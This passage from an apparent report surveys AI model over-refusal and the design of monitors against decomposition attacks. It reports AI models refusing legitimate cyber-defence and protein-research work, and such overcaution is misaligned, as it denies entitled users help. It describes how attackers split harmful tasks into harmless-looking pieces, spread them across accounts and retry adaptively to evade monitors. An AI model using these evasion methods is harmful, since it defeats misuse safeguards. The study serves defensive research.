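If one benign request in 2,000 seeks restricted help, and the service refuses all of those and nothing else, the overall refusal rate is 0.05%. The published average doesn't rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe, which contributes to the final system's decisions, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

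Models refused 12.2% of the legitimate requests from the cyber-defence competition described earlier. *Defensive Refusal Bias* reports higher rates for some of the most important work: 43.8% for making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, and 22.7% for assessing vulnerabilities. Users who explained that they had permission got more refusals, perhaps because the models took the explanation for a jailbreak. Attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, so refusals hinder defenders more.

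### Measuring unnecessary refusal

The standard benchmarks would miss much of this. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, and OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and gave them to six models. The classic tests of unnecessary refusal were nearly saturated, so they do little to distinguish current models. The study also logged refusals by the models separately from blocks by the providers' classifiers, which is sensible because a user may encounter either.

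Models still differ widely in how often they refuse specialist questions. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set request the same task for different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous organism, and a protein that is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled pathogen. They ran each prompt five times on 19 models, whose refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

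A model can refuse often without being good at recognizing danger, so Weidener and colleagues subtract the refusal rate on ordinary proteins from the rate on the most dangerous targets. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than earlier versions on the dangerous targets but scored 65% lower, apparently because it refused more ordinary research.

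This score counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt (one with both legitimate and harmful uses) as a success, even though the prompts describe legitimate research. It therefore leaves out the harm that refusals do to legitimate researchers, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to refuse a piece.

Refusals do more damage in long projects. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal can stop an entire automated research process run by a model. Sharma and colleagues found an extra refusal rate of 3.4% for chemistry. If each step independently had that chance of being refused, about half of all 20-step projects would hit at least one refusal. A rule aimed at people who split up harmful work would therefore repeatedly interrupt those who split up honest work.

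None of these benchmarks weights its prompts by how many people need each kind of help, so a developer cannot use them to work out $r$. They also mostly measure refusal as yes or no. Weidener and colleagues did record partial answers and found that nine of the 18 leading models gave hedged, incomplete help with dual-use prompts, which a count of refusals would miss.

### Giving part of the answer

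Models can stay more useful under a restriction by giving partial help, and OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches them to do this. Yuan and colleagues start the training with examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless questions in full, gives general information without operational detail when a subject is restricted, and refuses when even that would be unsafe, explaining why and offering alternatives.

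In the reinforcement learning described earlier, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Suppose that a detailed answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. If the overview is worth 60% of a full answer to the 50,000 legitimate users of a piece, their total loss is the same as if 20,000 of them had been refused outright.

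OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Whether a response is allowed now depends on whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the prompt seeks advice on wrongdoing. This also reduces the sensitivity to wording that o3 showed when it answered only one of two equivalent requests.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They rated similar shares of the two models' answers safe (90% and 87%). Automated grading suggests a smaller gain for legitimate users. Among answers judged safe, helpfulness rose only slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, but much more on malicious prompts, where the safe-completion model replaced bare refusals with explanations and alternatives. Results were more encouraging on 620 prompts related to biological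 risk, where helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale with no loss of safety.

Mistakes also became less serious. Graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much more than their safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more limited change that makes refusals more informative without changing when the model refuses.

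Safe-completion training still cannot account for how someone will combine the answers, because each grader gets only one prompt and one response. Suppose a harmful program needs six ordinary functions. None of them materially lowers the barrier to harm by itself, so a complete answer to each earns the full reward, and training makes the model more likely to supply all six.

A developer could write a special rule that teaches the model to discuss one of the functions only in general terms. But legitimate programmers need a function that runs, and an overview might give them much less than 60% of its value. With 50,000 of them for each misuser, they would together lose almost as much as if the model had refused.

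## Judging requests together

A friend who keeps track of Ana's questions can tell her about his folding chairs and still protect the surprise. He answers her first two questions and refuses the third, whichever it is. Someone who asks only about the chairs still gets an answer.

A per-request classifier has to treat a piece the same way for everyone, so blocking it also denies it to every legitimate user who wants it. A stateful monitor uses information from earlier requests to judge the current one. It can refuse a piece to users who already have the others while still allowing it for everyone else, provided that it has stored the right information and can connect the requests.

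### Why a fixed window is not enough

The simplest kind of memory is a window containing the last few requests. La Malfa and colleagues prove that their theorem about judging without history extends to windows of any fixed length. For a monitor that sees only the latest $h$ requests in a conversation of $N$ turns, where $h < N$, they construct two conversations that differ only in the first request. That request makes the last answer harmful in the malicious conversation, while the user in the benign conversation needs the last answer. By the last request, the first has dropped out of the window, so the monitor sees the same text in both cases and has to make the same decision.

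A longer window helps only if the conversation fits inside it. The result applies to a service that cuts off old messages, or one that checks only the last hundred requests from an account that has sent thousands, but not to a model that reads the whole conversation.

### What a running summary must preserve

A monitor can instead keep a summary of the conversation and update it at every turn. La Malfa and colleagues call this a watchman. If $s_{t-1}$ is the previous summary, $y_{t-1}$ the last answer and $x_t$ the new request, the new summary is

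$$s_t = \delta_t(s_{t-1}, y_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The service then uses only $x_t$ and $s_t$ to decide how to respond. The summary can leave out almost everything, but it has to preserve whether the current request is safe to answer. As before, answering is unsafe if it could lead to harm even when the service refuses everything afterwards. Two histories may share a summary only if the current request is safe to answer in both cases or unsafe in both.

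With such a summary, the service can refuse whenever answering is unsafe and answer otherwise. This prevents every failure because the service gives its last real answer in any conversation when answering is safe and refuses everything after it, so by definition the conversation cannot end in harm. If the service refuses every request, La Malfa and colleagues assume that no harm results.

The same rule helps benign users under two further conditions. First, whenever a benign user needs an answer, answering must be safe given their history. Second, if several benign users reach the same summary with the same request, a single answer must be useful to all of them.

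The first condition is hard to meet. A caterer might need to know about the bakery, the chairs and the cousin, and a friend who judged only by the questions could not tell her from Ana. Memory helps when legitimate users want only one or two of the pieces. If they want the complete set, the service again has to choose between refusing them and helping the attacker.

### Eight states and three bits

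La Malfa and colleagues also prove how large an exact summary may need to be. For any number $m$ of relevant pieces, there is a game of $2m$ turns in which the monitor needs at least $2^m$ different states, and $2^m$ are enough.

With $m = 3$, Ana's friend needs eight states. During the first three turns, Ana may ask about the bakery, the chairs and her cousin, or replace any of these questions with talk about the weather. The table shows what her friend has to remember.

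| Answers Ana already has | Memory | Question to refuse next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | None |
| Bakery | 100 | None |
| Chairs | 010 | None |
| Cousin | 001 | None |
| Bakery and chairs | 110 | Cousin |
| Bakery and cousin | 101 | Chairs |
| Chairs and cousin | 011 | Bakery |
| All three | 111 | Too late |

He can't merge the first four rows, even though he refuses nothing in any of them. Suppose he remembers only that Ana has one answer, not which one. She now asks about the chairs and then about her cousin. If her first answer was about the bakery, the answer about her cousin completes the set. If it was about the chairs, she has asked the same thing twice and still knows nothing about the bakery. His memory is the same in both cases, so he must either give the secret away in the first or refuse unnecessarily in the second. A similar argument shows that he can't merge any other pair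 of rows.

Each added piece doubles the number of possible states but adds only one bit to the memory needed to record the current one. Three pieces give eight states and need three bits. Thirty pieces give more than a billion states, and the current one still fits in four bytes.

It can be much harder to work out which combinations are dangerous. Suppose a monitor has kept $n$ earlier items and can ask an oracle whether a given subset of them would be harmful when combined with the new request. If harmful combinations follow no pattern, the monitor may have to check all $2^n$ subsets, or about a million for 20 items. But if adding information never makes a harmful set harmless, one check of the whole set is enough. That assumption is reasonable for most knowledge, since an attacker can ignore the answers they don't need.

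Neither bound means a monitor is hard to train. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a learner can efficiently learn from labelled examples the kind of rule behind the $2^m$ states. In Ana's case, the learner has to find out which three questions matter, but it doesn't need to see all eight combinations.

A learned monitor will make mistakes, however. Let $\delta_{\text{FN}}$ be the highest rate at which it mistakes an unsafe history for a safe one. Over $N$ turns, the probability of failure is at most

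$$N\,\delta_{\text{FN}},$$

or 10% for a 1% error rate over ten turns. This has to be the rate on the histories that the monitor handles worst. A monitor could miss 1% of unsafe histories on average and still fail every time against an attacker who finds the ones it misses.

### A cheap monitor for one conversation

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives some direct evidence that history helps distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. It reports that a model's internal activity separated the two best when the model had processed the full conversation, and that removing the history generally made the separation worse. The signal also grew stronger towards the end of successful attacks, perhaps because the later requests were more openly harmful. The result may therefore apply more to escalation than to composition.

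*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tests attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps within a single context. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,634 tasks for language-model agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a split version. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o.

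The defence is an inexpensive language model with a carefully written prompt. After each new step, it judges all the steps so far together, so evidence can build up even if no single step is suspicious. The best version had a defence success rate of 93%, higher than that of the larger o3-mini model, and it cost 90% less with half the delay. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks. The researchers conclude that defending against these attacks is "surprisingly easy".

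That conclusion depends on how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work, and later tests by other researchers are less encouraging. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on chemistry and cybersecurity conversations, where the benign ones used much of the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. With GPT-5.2 as the monitor, the method blocked 35.2% of benign conversations and missed 41.2% of harmful ones. With a small Qwen model, it blocked only 10.2% of benign conversations but missed 83.1% of harmful ones. Another group, which built the TwinGate monitor described below, found that a version with a fixed window wrongly flagged more than 10% of benign requests.

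These tests used different data and monitor models, so they don't contradict the 93% figure. But they suggest that the task is easy only when benign and harmful conversations look quite different.

### Refusal data made of histories

Shen and colleagues, who study harm by composition, argue that a monitor should check the model's proposed answer as well as the questions, because the same questions can produce either a general overview or the missing details. Their monitor, TurnGate, receives the previous turns, the new request and the proposed answer. It then either passes the answer on or replaces it with a refusal.

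To train it, they needed to label the right moment to refuse. They define this as the first turn $t^*$ at which the conversation, including the proposed answer, contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal. An automated attacker produced 8,000 successful conversations from 400 harmful goals, and an evaluator given the goal marked $t^*$ in each. A further 8,000 conversations are benign and have no such turn.

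The researchers first trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on individual turns, each labeled "pass" or "block" and shown with its full history. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for blocking at $t^*$ and penalizing it for missing that turn, blocking too early or blocking a benign conversation. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors based on the same model, all of which could read the full conversation and the proposed answer. The figures are percentages of conversations.

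| Training | Benign blocked | Harmful missed | Harmful blocked early | Harmful blocked at $t^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 70.8 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| One label per conversation | 39.1 | 8.9 | 62.9 | 28.2 |
| One label per turn | 7.0 | 73.8 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| One label per turn, weighted by the cost of a mistake | 16.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

The first and last rows show that refusal data can help again when the examples are labelled histories. The model and its input are the same in both rows, but training cut the share of harmful conversations missed from 70.8% to 17.7% and also reduced the share of benign conversations blocked. The history contains the deciding fact that an ambiguous piece lacks on its own, and the model can learn to look for it.

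The labels also have to indicate when to refuse. The monitor with one label per conversation learned which conversations were dangerous, but not how far they could safely continue. Although it missed the fewest attacks, it blocked 39.1% of benign conversations.

Gaps in training coverage are a problem here too. A version of TurnGate trained only on chemistry missed 11.8% of harmful chemistry conversations but 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity ones. In live tests, an attacker that adapted to refusals succeeded 26% of the time with five attempts and almost 68% with 25.

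The main comparison doesn't show how much TurnGate gains from reading the answers. With GPT-5.2 and no extra training, a monitor that read only the requests missed 41.2% of attacks, while one that also read the answers missed 78.7%. However, the requests-only monitor blocked twice as many benign conversations. The benign conversations also had different goals from the harmful ones, so TurnGate was never tested on a legitimate user who wanted the complete set of answers. Blocking 16.6% of benign conversations that resemble attacks would already be too much for most services.

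### Keeping the most suspicious requests

An attacker who starts a new conversation for each piece escapes any monitor that looks at one conversation at a time. If all the conversations come from the same account, the service can still connect them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested defences of this kind with data from Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, their paper that supplied the biology questions discussed earlier.

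The researchers first tried judging each request separately. They split ordinary biology questions, which models answer, and dangerous ones, which models refuse, into pieces, and tested whether a classifier could tell which kind of question a piece came from. The standard Llama Guard classifier had an AUROC of 0.60 on these pieces, a little better than guessing, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the data raised its AUROC to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on jailbreaks. Since the two sets of pieces came from different questions, the classifier may have improved partly by learning which subjects were dangerous.

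Next, they gave a classifier a window of the account's latest requests, up to about a hundred. This worked when half the requests were harmful but failed when harmless requests greatly outnumbered the harmful ones, because the earlier pieces had left the window. La Malfa and colleagues later proved that any fixed window has this weakness.

The alternative keeps the requests that look most suspicious, however old they are. The trained Llama Guard scores each request, and a buffer holds the 30 with the highest scores. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the buffer and decides whether the account is misusing the service. If so, the service denies all further requests from that account. The researchers tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the buffer raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single requests to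 0.86 for accounts. With Llama Guard as the judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a monitor also needs a judge that can reason about the stored requests.

Large numbers of harmless requests still raised the false positive rate substantially. The buffer also relies on scoring each request separately, which well-chosen pieces evade. If a piece looked no more suspicious than the other 399 requests, it would have a 7.5% chance of being among the 30 in the buffer. The method therefore works best against attackers whose pieces are slightly suspicious, and only if the service can trace their requests to one stable account.

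### Clusters of related requests

Attackers can also spread the pieces across several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack to test defences against it. One model directs a cybersecurity task and gives stronger agents small parts of it, described as ordinary engineering work, so that none of them can see the whole. The directing model solved none of the tasks alone but 37% to 40% with the agents' help. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor that read one agent's context at a time caught nearly all the attacks that stayed in a single context but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

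Their defence handles each new request in four steps.

1. A standard monitor gives the request and its context a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the text into a vector $e_t$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then finds the existing cluster whose centre $c_j$ is most similar:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \langle e_t, c_j\rangle.$$

3. If the similarity is high enough, the request joins that cluster. Otherwise it starts a new one. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious members, which may come from many accounts.
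4. If the request is suspicious by itself, or the cluster has built up enough moderately suspicious members, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and few requests reach the last step. About 99% of requests therefore took little longer than with the standard monitor, while the rest had to wait for the language model.

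The researchers hid 50 attacks in a stream of benign coding and web-browsing sessions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
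| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the higher level of benign traffic, a more aggressive clustering setting caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of benign conversations. The standard monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. Clustering also caught attacks sooner. By one measure, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4, which is still high.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 of the benign ones. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and the monitor's advantage shrank as benign traffic grew. The benign sessions were also mostly unrelated to security. The judge is instructed to treat offensive steps that recur across sessions as strong evidence of misuse, but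 colleagues testing their own company's systems from separate accounts would produce the same pattern. The instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed detection, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the system so that it consults several related clusters and removes duplicates. To their surprise, the system also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. Clustering seems to work well against repeated prompts, which are easier to detect than pieces of a larger request that have nothing obvious in common.

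### Learning which pieces belong together

Requests about the same subject often have similar vectors, but the pieces of one harmful task may have little in common. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to give such pieces similar vectors. Their system reads only the text of each request and has no account, address or conversation to link it to others.

The training data contain 8,681 harmful tasks, each split into pieces by three different models, along with about 250,000 benign tasks that the same models split and 600,000 separate benign requests. Using the same models for both kinds of task prevents the monitor from simply recognizing a model's writing style. Let $z_i$ be the vector for a harmful piece and $P(i)$ the other examples from the same task. For each example $p$ in $P(i)$, define

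$$q_{ip} = \frac{e^{\,z_i^\top z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{\,z_i^\top z_k/\tau}},$$

where $k$ runs over all the other examples in the training batch and $\tau$ controls how sharply $q_{ip}$ responds to differences in similarity. Training minimizes the average of $-\log q_{ip}$ over $P(i)$. This average falls when pieces of the same task move closer together and everything else moves away from them. Benign requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful pieces without gathering them into groups of their own.

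The original harmful task also belongs to $P(i)$. Two pieces may seem unrelated to each other, but each is related to the task it came from, so the task links them. Performance fell substantially when the researchers left the original tasks out. This method offers another way to use refusal data, since it uses the label to teach the model which requests belong together instead of which ones to refuse.

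In use, TwinGate first checks whether a request is nearly identical to an earlier one and, if so, repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its trained vector is close enough to that of any earlier request. The first check protects people who ask common questions, but it also lets an attacker get answers to those questions.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks that were not in its training data, while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. On average, the first block came at the second or third piece. Against a live attacker, it cut the attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%, or to 18% when the attacker had a copy of the trained model. The system handled more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors, and 99% of requests took less than 300 milliseconds.

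At a rate of 0.2% per request, somebody who sent 50 requests would have almost a 10% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if mistakes were independent. TwinGate also doesn't check whether the set of pieces is complete, so it may refuse the second of two related questions that are harmless together. In the earlier test with matched benign requests, it was one of the defences that did no better than chance.

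### The privacy cost of remembering

All these monitors require a service to keep information about its users, including many who have done nothing wrong.

| Monitor | What the service keeps | Whose requests it connects |
|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | The current conversation, with answers | One user's, within a conversation |
| Buffer of suspicious requests | Up to 30 requests per account | One account's, across conversations |
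| Clusters of related requests | Cluster centres and suspicious excerpts | Those of many accounts |
| TwinGate | Vectors for requests from all traffic | Those of everyone, without identities |

TurnGate needs the least information because it uses only the current conversation, which a chat service already has. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies image stories whose hateful meaning emerges only over several panels, and recommends that providers keep a user's requests in order and judge them together before generating each new image. A platform that only hosts the finished stories lacks even this record and must judge the story itself. Judging the finished story avoids tracking users, but it works only when somebody publishes the combined result.

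The account buffer keeps a lasting record of a person's most suspicious-looking questions, which may include sensitive ones about health, drugs or crime. It also gives a service a reason to demand stronger proof of identity, since attackers can otherwise open new accounts. Clustering doesn't require knowing who anyone is, but it can use one person's conversation as evidence against another. The judge may read excerpts from several strangers' conversations before deciding whether to answer.

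TwinGate doesn't use names, and it stores vectors instead of text. But the vectors have to preserve a lot about what people asked so that the system can match requests. Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the vectors indefinitely would violate privacy principles and fill the available memory. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor can hold about 6 million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second.

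Deleting old records protects privacy but recreates the fixed window, because an attacker can wait until the first piece is deleted. To reduce this problem, the researchers merge similar old requests into a single vector and delete the ones that have gone longest without a match. They tested this with the pieces of each attack spread as far apart as possible. Detection stayed close to its original level when the memory could hold a quarter of all requests, fell noticeably at 15%, and became much worse at 10%. A quarter of all traffic is still a large archive, and it would have to grow with every extra day a service wanted to cover.

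The theory of running summaries suggests that a monitor could keep much less. Ana's friend needs only three bits, and they reveal nothing about the rest of the conversation. But he can keep so little only because he already knows the secret and which three answers would reveal it. A service that doesn't know in advance which tasks to look for can't tell which details will matter later, so it has to keep more of what its users wrote.

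## When the service cannot see who combines the answers

Suppose Ana's friends compare notes every evening and forget nothing. One day a stranger asks the baker about Saturday, another asks the neighbour about his chairs, and a third asks whether the cousin is in town. The friends' notes would be the same whether the three were reporting to Ana, which would spoil the surprise, or had never met, which would do no harm.

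Keeping every request forever would not solve this problem. The service's records would contain what people asked and which accounts they used, but the harm from combining answers depends on where those answers go afterwards. Sun and colleagues worked out the best any monitor could do in this situation, then tested ten policies against that limit.

### Accounts and the people behind them

Their model groups requests in two ways. A linkable group contains the requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing and other records. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers reach the same person or team. Monitors work with linkable groups, but harm depends on access coalitions. The two often differ because one person may have several accounts and unrelated colleagues may share one.

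Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can use accounts the service cannot link to each other, and combine the answers where the service cannot see. They did not measure how often real attackers manage this. If an attacker leaves a trace that links the accounts, the service has more information than their model allows, and the limit no longer applies.

In this setting, the defender cannot see who combines the answers but is otherwise as strong as possible. It has the complete history and unlimited computing power, and it can know exactly what help each request would provide. Even so, its records are the same whether the people who receive the answers pool them or never meet, so it has to make the same decisions in both cases.

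### The cost of stopping one attempt

The defender can still refuse some requests for a piece, at the expense of legitimate users who want the same help. By the formula given earlier, the lowest attack success rate that the service can guarantee is

$$\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

Here $B$ is the average number of legitimate requests that the service refuses, and $D$ is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of legitimate requests for the task's least-requested indispensable piece. The formula applies when the attacker tries each piece once and the service cannot tell the attacker from legitimate users. If the service refuses the attacker's request for a piece with probability $r$, it must also refuse each of the $n$ legitimate requests for that piece with probability $r$, so it refuses $rn$ of them on average.

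Take one task with four indispensable pieces, each wanted by 100 legitimate users. A service might refuse every request for any of the four with the same probability $q$, deciding separately each time. The attacker needs all four answers, so to cut attack success to 10% the service needs

$$(1-q)^4 = 0.1,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.44$. It would refuse about 175 of the 400 legitimate requests.

If the service chose one piece and refused it 90% of the time, it would get the same protection by refusing 90 of the 400, or 22.5%. The formula gives the same result, with $B = 90$ and $D = 100$. Spreading the refusals across pieces takes nearly twice as many refusals because the service often refuses an attacker two or three pieces when refusing one would have been enough. The drawback of concentrating them is that nine in ten people who want the chosen piece get nothing.

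### Why a second attempt makes things worse

If everyone can try again once after a refusal, the service can stop an attacker only by refusing both attempts. It cannot tell attackers from legitimate users, so it must also refuse legitimate users' second attempts. Each person it turns away now accounts for two refusals.

To keep refusals at or below 22.5% of legitimate requests, the service can turn away only about 51 of the 100 people who want the chosen piece. It then refuses about 101 of 451 requests, including the repeats. Attack success rises from 10% to about 49%, or to 78% with five attempts each.

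Part of this increase comes from how the service counts refusals. Sun and colleagues also count the people who never get an answer, and extra attempts don't change that number. The service can hold attack success at 10% by refusing the same 90 people every time they ask. A developer who cares more about lost customers than total refusals may prefer this measure, although being refused five times is worse than being refused once.

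The result also assumes that legitimate users retry in the same way as attackers. But a legitimate user might give up after one refusal while an attacker keeps going. A service that could detect this difference could use it to help identify attackers.

Repeated attempts also let the attacker learn. The attacker sees whether each request got through, but the service never finds out whether a request it refused came from an attacker or a customer. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who could not adapt had a median success rate of 47.2%, while one who learned only from which requests the service had allowed or blocked reached 99.4%. The service's behaviour stayed fixed in these simulations while the attacker learned, so a monitor that its developers keep updating might do better.

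### When legitimate users are easy to recognize

The trade-off is much better if the service can recognize most of its legitimate users. Suppose the neighbour lends his chairs to the same few families every month. He can turn away anyone new who asks about them, and hardly any of his usual borrowers will notice.

Sun and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on their 91 programming tasks and the matched benign requests. The rule refuses any unfamiliar group's first request for one chosen piece of each task. If all the legitimate requests for a piece come from one stable, familiar group, the rule stops every single-attempt attack and wrongly refuses only 0.80% of the matched requests. If each legitimate user is also unfamiliar, the rate of wrongful refusals is the 17.5% given earlier. Only the grouping of the requests differs between the two cases.

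Real traffic probably falls somewhere between these extremes. Across 800 random groupings, with the rule allowed to refuse 1% of matched requests, median attack success was 80%, and most results fell between 36% and 91%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a service's legitimate users are grouped, and there are no public data on that.

Results in the favourable case are also poor when people can retry. With refusals held to 1% of matched requests, the attack success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. The familiar group therefore helps only if newcomers cannot retry after a refusal.

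### Ten policies against the limit

Sun and colleagues then tested whether existing types of monitor come close to the limit. They compared eight defences with a policy that blocked nothing and one given exact information about the help each request would provide. A policy counted as usable only if it wrongly refused at most 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary requests for unrelated help.

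They set each policy's threshold on one set of task families and tested it on two other sets. The first test set came from the same broad kinds of task as the training data, and the second consisted of 11 families that they had not used to build the defences. The table gives percentages for attackers who tried each piece once. Every policy in the table met the 0.5% limit on ordinary requests.

| Policy | Attack success, familiar kinds | Matched refused, familiar kinds | Attack success, unseen families | Matched refused, unseen families |
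|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cluster judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cumulative judge | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Direct judge | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Ledger judge | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Prototype matcher | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Exact knowledge, one record for all users | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

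No policy stopped many attacks while staying within both limits. On familiar kinds of task, the best policy within the limits, the cumulative judge, still let 97.6% of attacks through. On unfamiliar kinds, it stopped nearly all attacks, but only by refusing almost two thirds of the legitimate requests for the same help.

Badly set thresholds explain some, but not most, of these results. When the researchers chose new thresholds using the unseen families themselves, the best policy that refused no more than 1% of matched requests still had an attack success rate of 96.3%. Allowing it to refuse up to 10% lowered the attack success rate to 60.3%, and stopping every attack required refusing 65.4% of matched requests.

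The policy in the last row of the table makes no mistakes about what a request provides, and it keeps everyone's requests in one record. It stops every attack, but it also refuses customers whose requests happen to complete a set that other people started. When each account has its own record instead, the policy refuses no legitimate requests but stops no attacks, because each request in an attack comes from a new account. A version that is also given information about who will combine the answers stops every attack without refusing anyone else. All three versions identify what a request provides equally well, so the difference in results comes entirely from the information they have about whose answers belong together.

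If legitimate users are as hard to recognize as attackers and matched refusals are limited to 1%, even an ideal defender cannot guarantee an attack success rate below about 94% across the 91 tasks. The tested monitors failed mostly because the information they needed was missing, and better models would have improved the results only slightly.

An average over all traffic would hide most of the effect on benign requests. In one of the traffic mixes, only 0.061% of benign requests asked for the same help as a piece did. The policy with exact knowledge refused a quarter of these, which would add 0.0155 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

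In a separate check, two of the policies did succeed against single-attempt attacks in the settings where they stayed within the limits. The word-pattern classifier held the average attack success rate to 8.75% and the prototype matcher held it to zero, so the benchmark can detect a good defence. After one retry, both averages were close to 99%.

Attack success also depended on how many other people wanted the same piece. When matched benign requests were as common as attack requests, the cumulative judge limited success on the unseen families to about 40% with one attempt and 84% with five. When benign requests were more than eleven times as common, every policy within the limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

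### Synthetic tasks and constructed traffic

All the tasks are artificial programming exercises that the researchers ran in an isolated environment. They could run the code to check whether an attacker had obtained each piece, but harmful projects in chemistry or fraud may split up differently. The protected service was a set of DeepSeek models as they behaved on one day in July 2026.

More importantly, Sun and colleagues had to invent which accounts sent which requests and whose answers were pooled, because public records contain neither fact. They also ruled out clues in the wording, so their results cannot show how often attackers are indistinguishable from customers.

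Several of the monitors were also simplified copies that read only requests, while the original designs can read answers, tool activity or whole sessions. A poor score for the cluster judge therefore doesn't show that the results of the monitor it copies fail to replicate.

### Why clustering worked elsewhere

In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the original version of that monitor did catch most of the attacks spread over many accounts. This is compatible with the impossibility result because the two groups made different assumptions.

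| | Brown and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traces between accounts | Pieces of one attack resemble each other enough to cluster | Nothing reliably links them |
| Benign traffic | Mostly unrelated coding and web browsing | Includes many requests for the same help |
| What the monitor reads | The agent's context | Requests and account records |
| When the defence succeeds | It refuses at least one harmful request | The attacker never gets a complete set |

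The second row probably matters most. A group of similar security requests is suspicious by itself when nearly everyone else is doing unrelated work, but a similar group forms without any attack when hundreds of customers want the same help. Brown and colleagues saw a mild version of this when their monitor's advantage shrank as they added benign traffic, and they write that the monitor "does not solve" distributed misuse.

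The last row makes their figures look better than the stricter definition would. An attack counts as caught after one refusal, even though the attacker may ask again.

There is also evidence that attackers leave traces. The testers who attacked the clustering monitor used 1,159 user identities over 2,985 sessions, but the monitor flagged their harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the 2025 espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. A service that investigates afterward cannot take back its answers, but it can close the accounts and tell the victims.

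Clustering is worth using against attackers who are careless or repeat themselves, but it offers little against a task split into unrelated pieces that many other people also request.

### Supplying the missing fact

Sun and colleagues list several ways around their result. Each either gives the service information that the requests do not contain or limits what anyone can do with the answers.

Verifying identity links requests to a person instead of an account. If every user had exactly one account, a monitor that kept a separate record for each would record all the pieces whenever one person asked for them all. It would still not detect several people who split the requests among themselves. Two verified customers can also have very different plans for the same answer.

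A service can make it harder for an attacker to pose as a new user by requiring a fee, a waiting period or an identity check for each account. These barely affect a customer who signs up once, but an attacker who needs a new account for every piece has to go through them each time. Limiting repeated attempts also keeps the service closer to the single-attempt formula, but it annoys people whose first request was refused by mistake.

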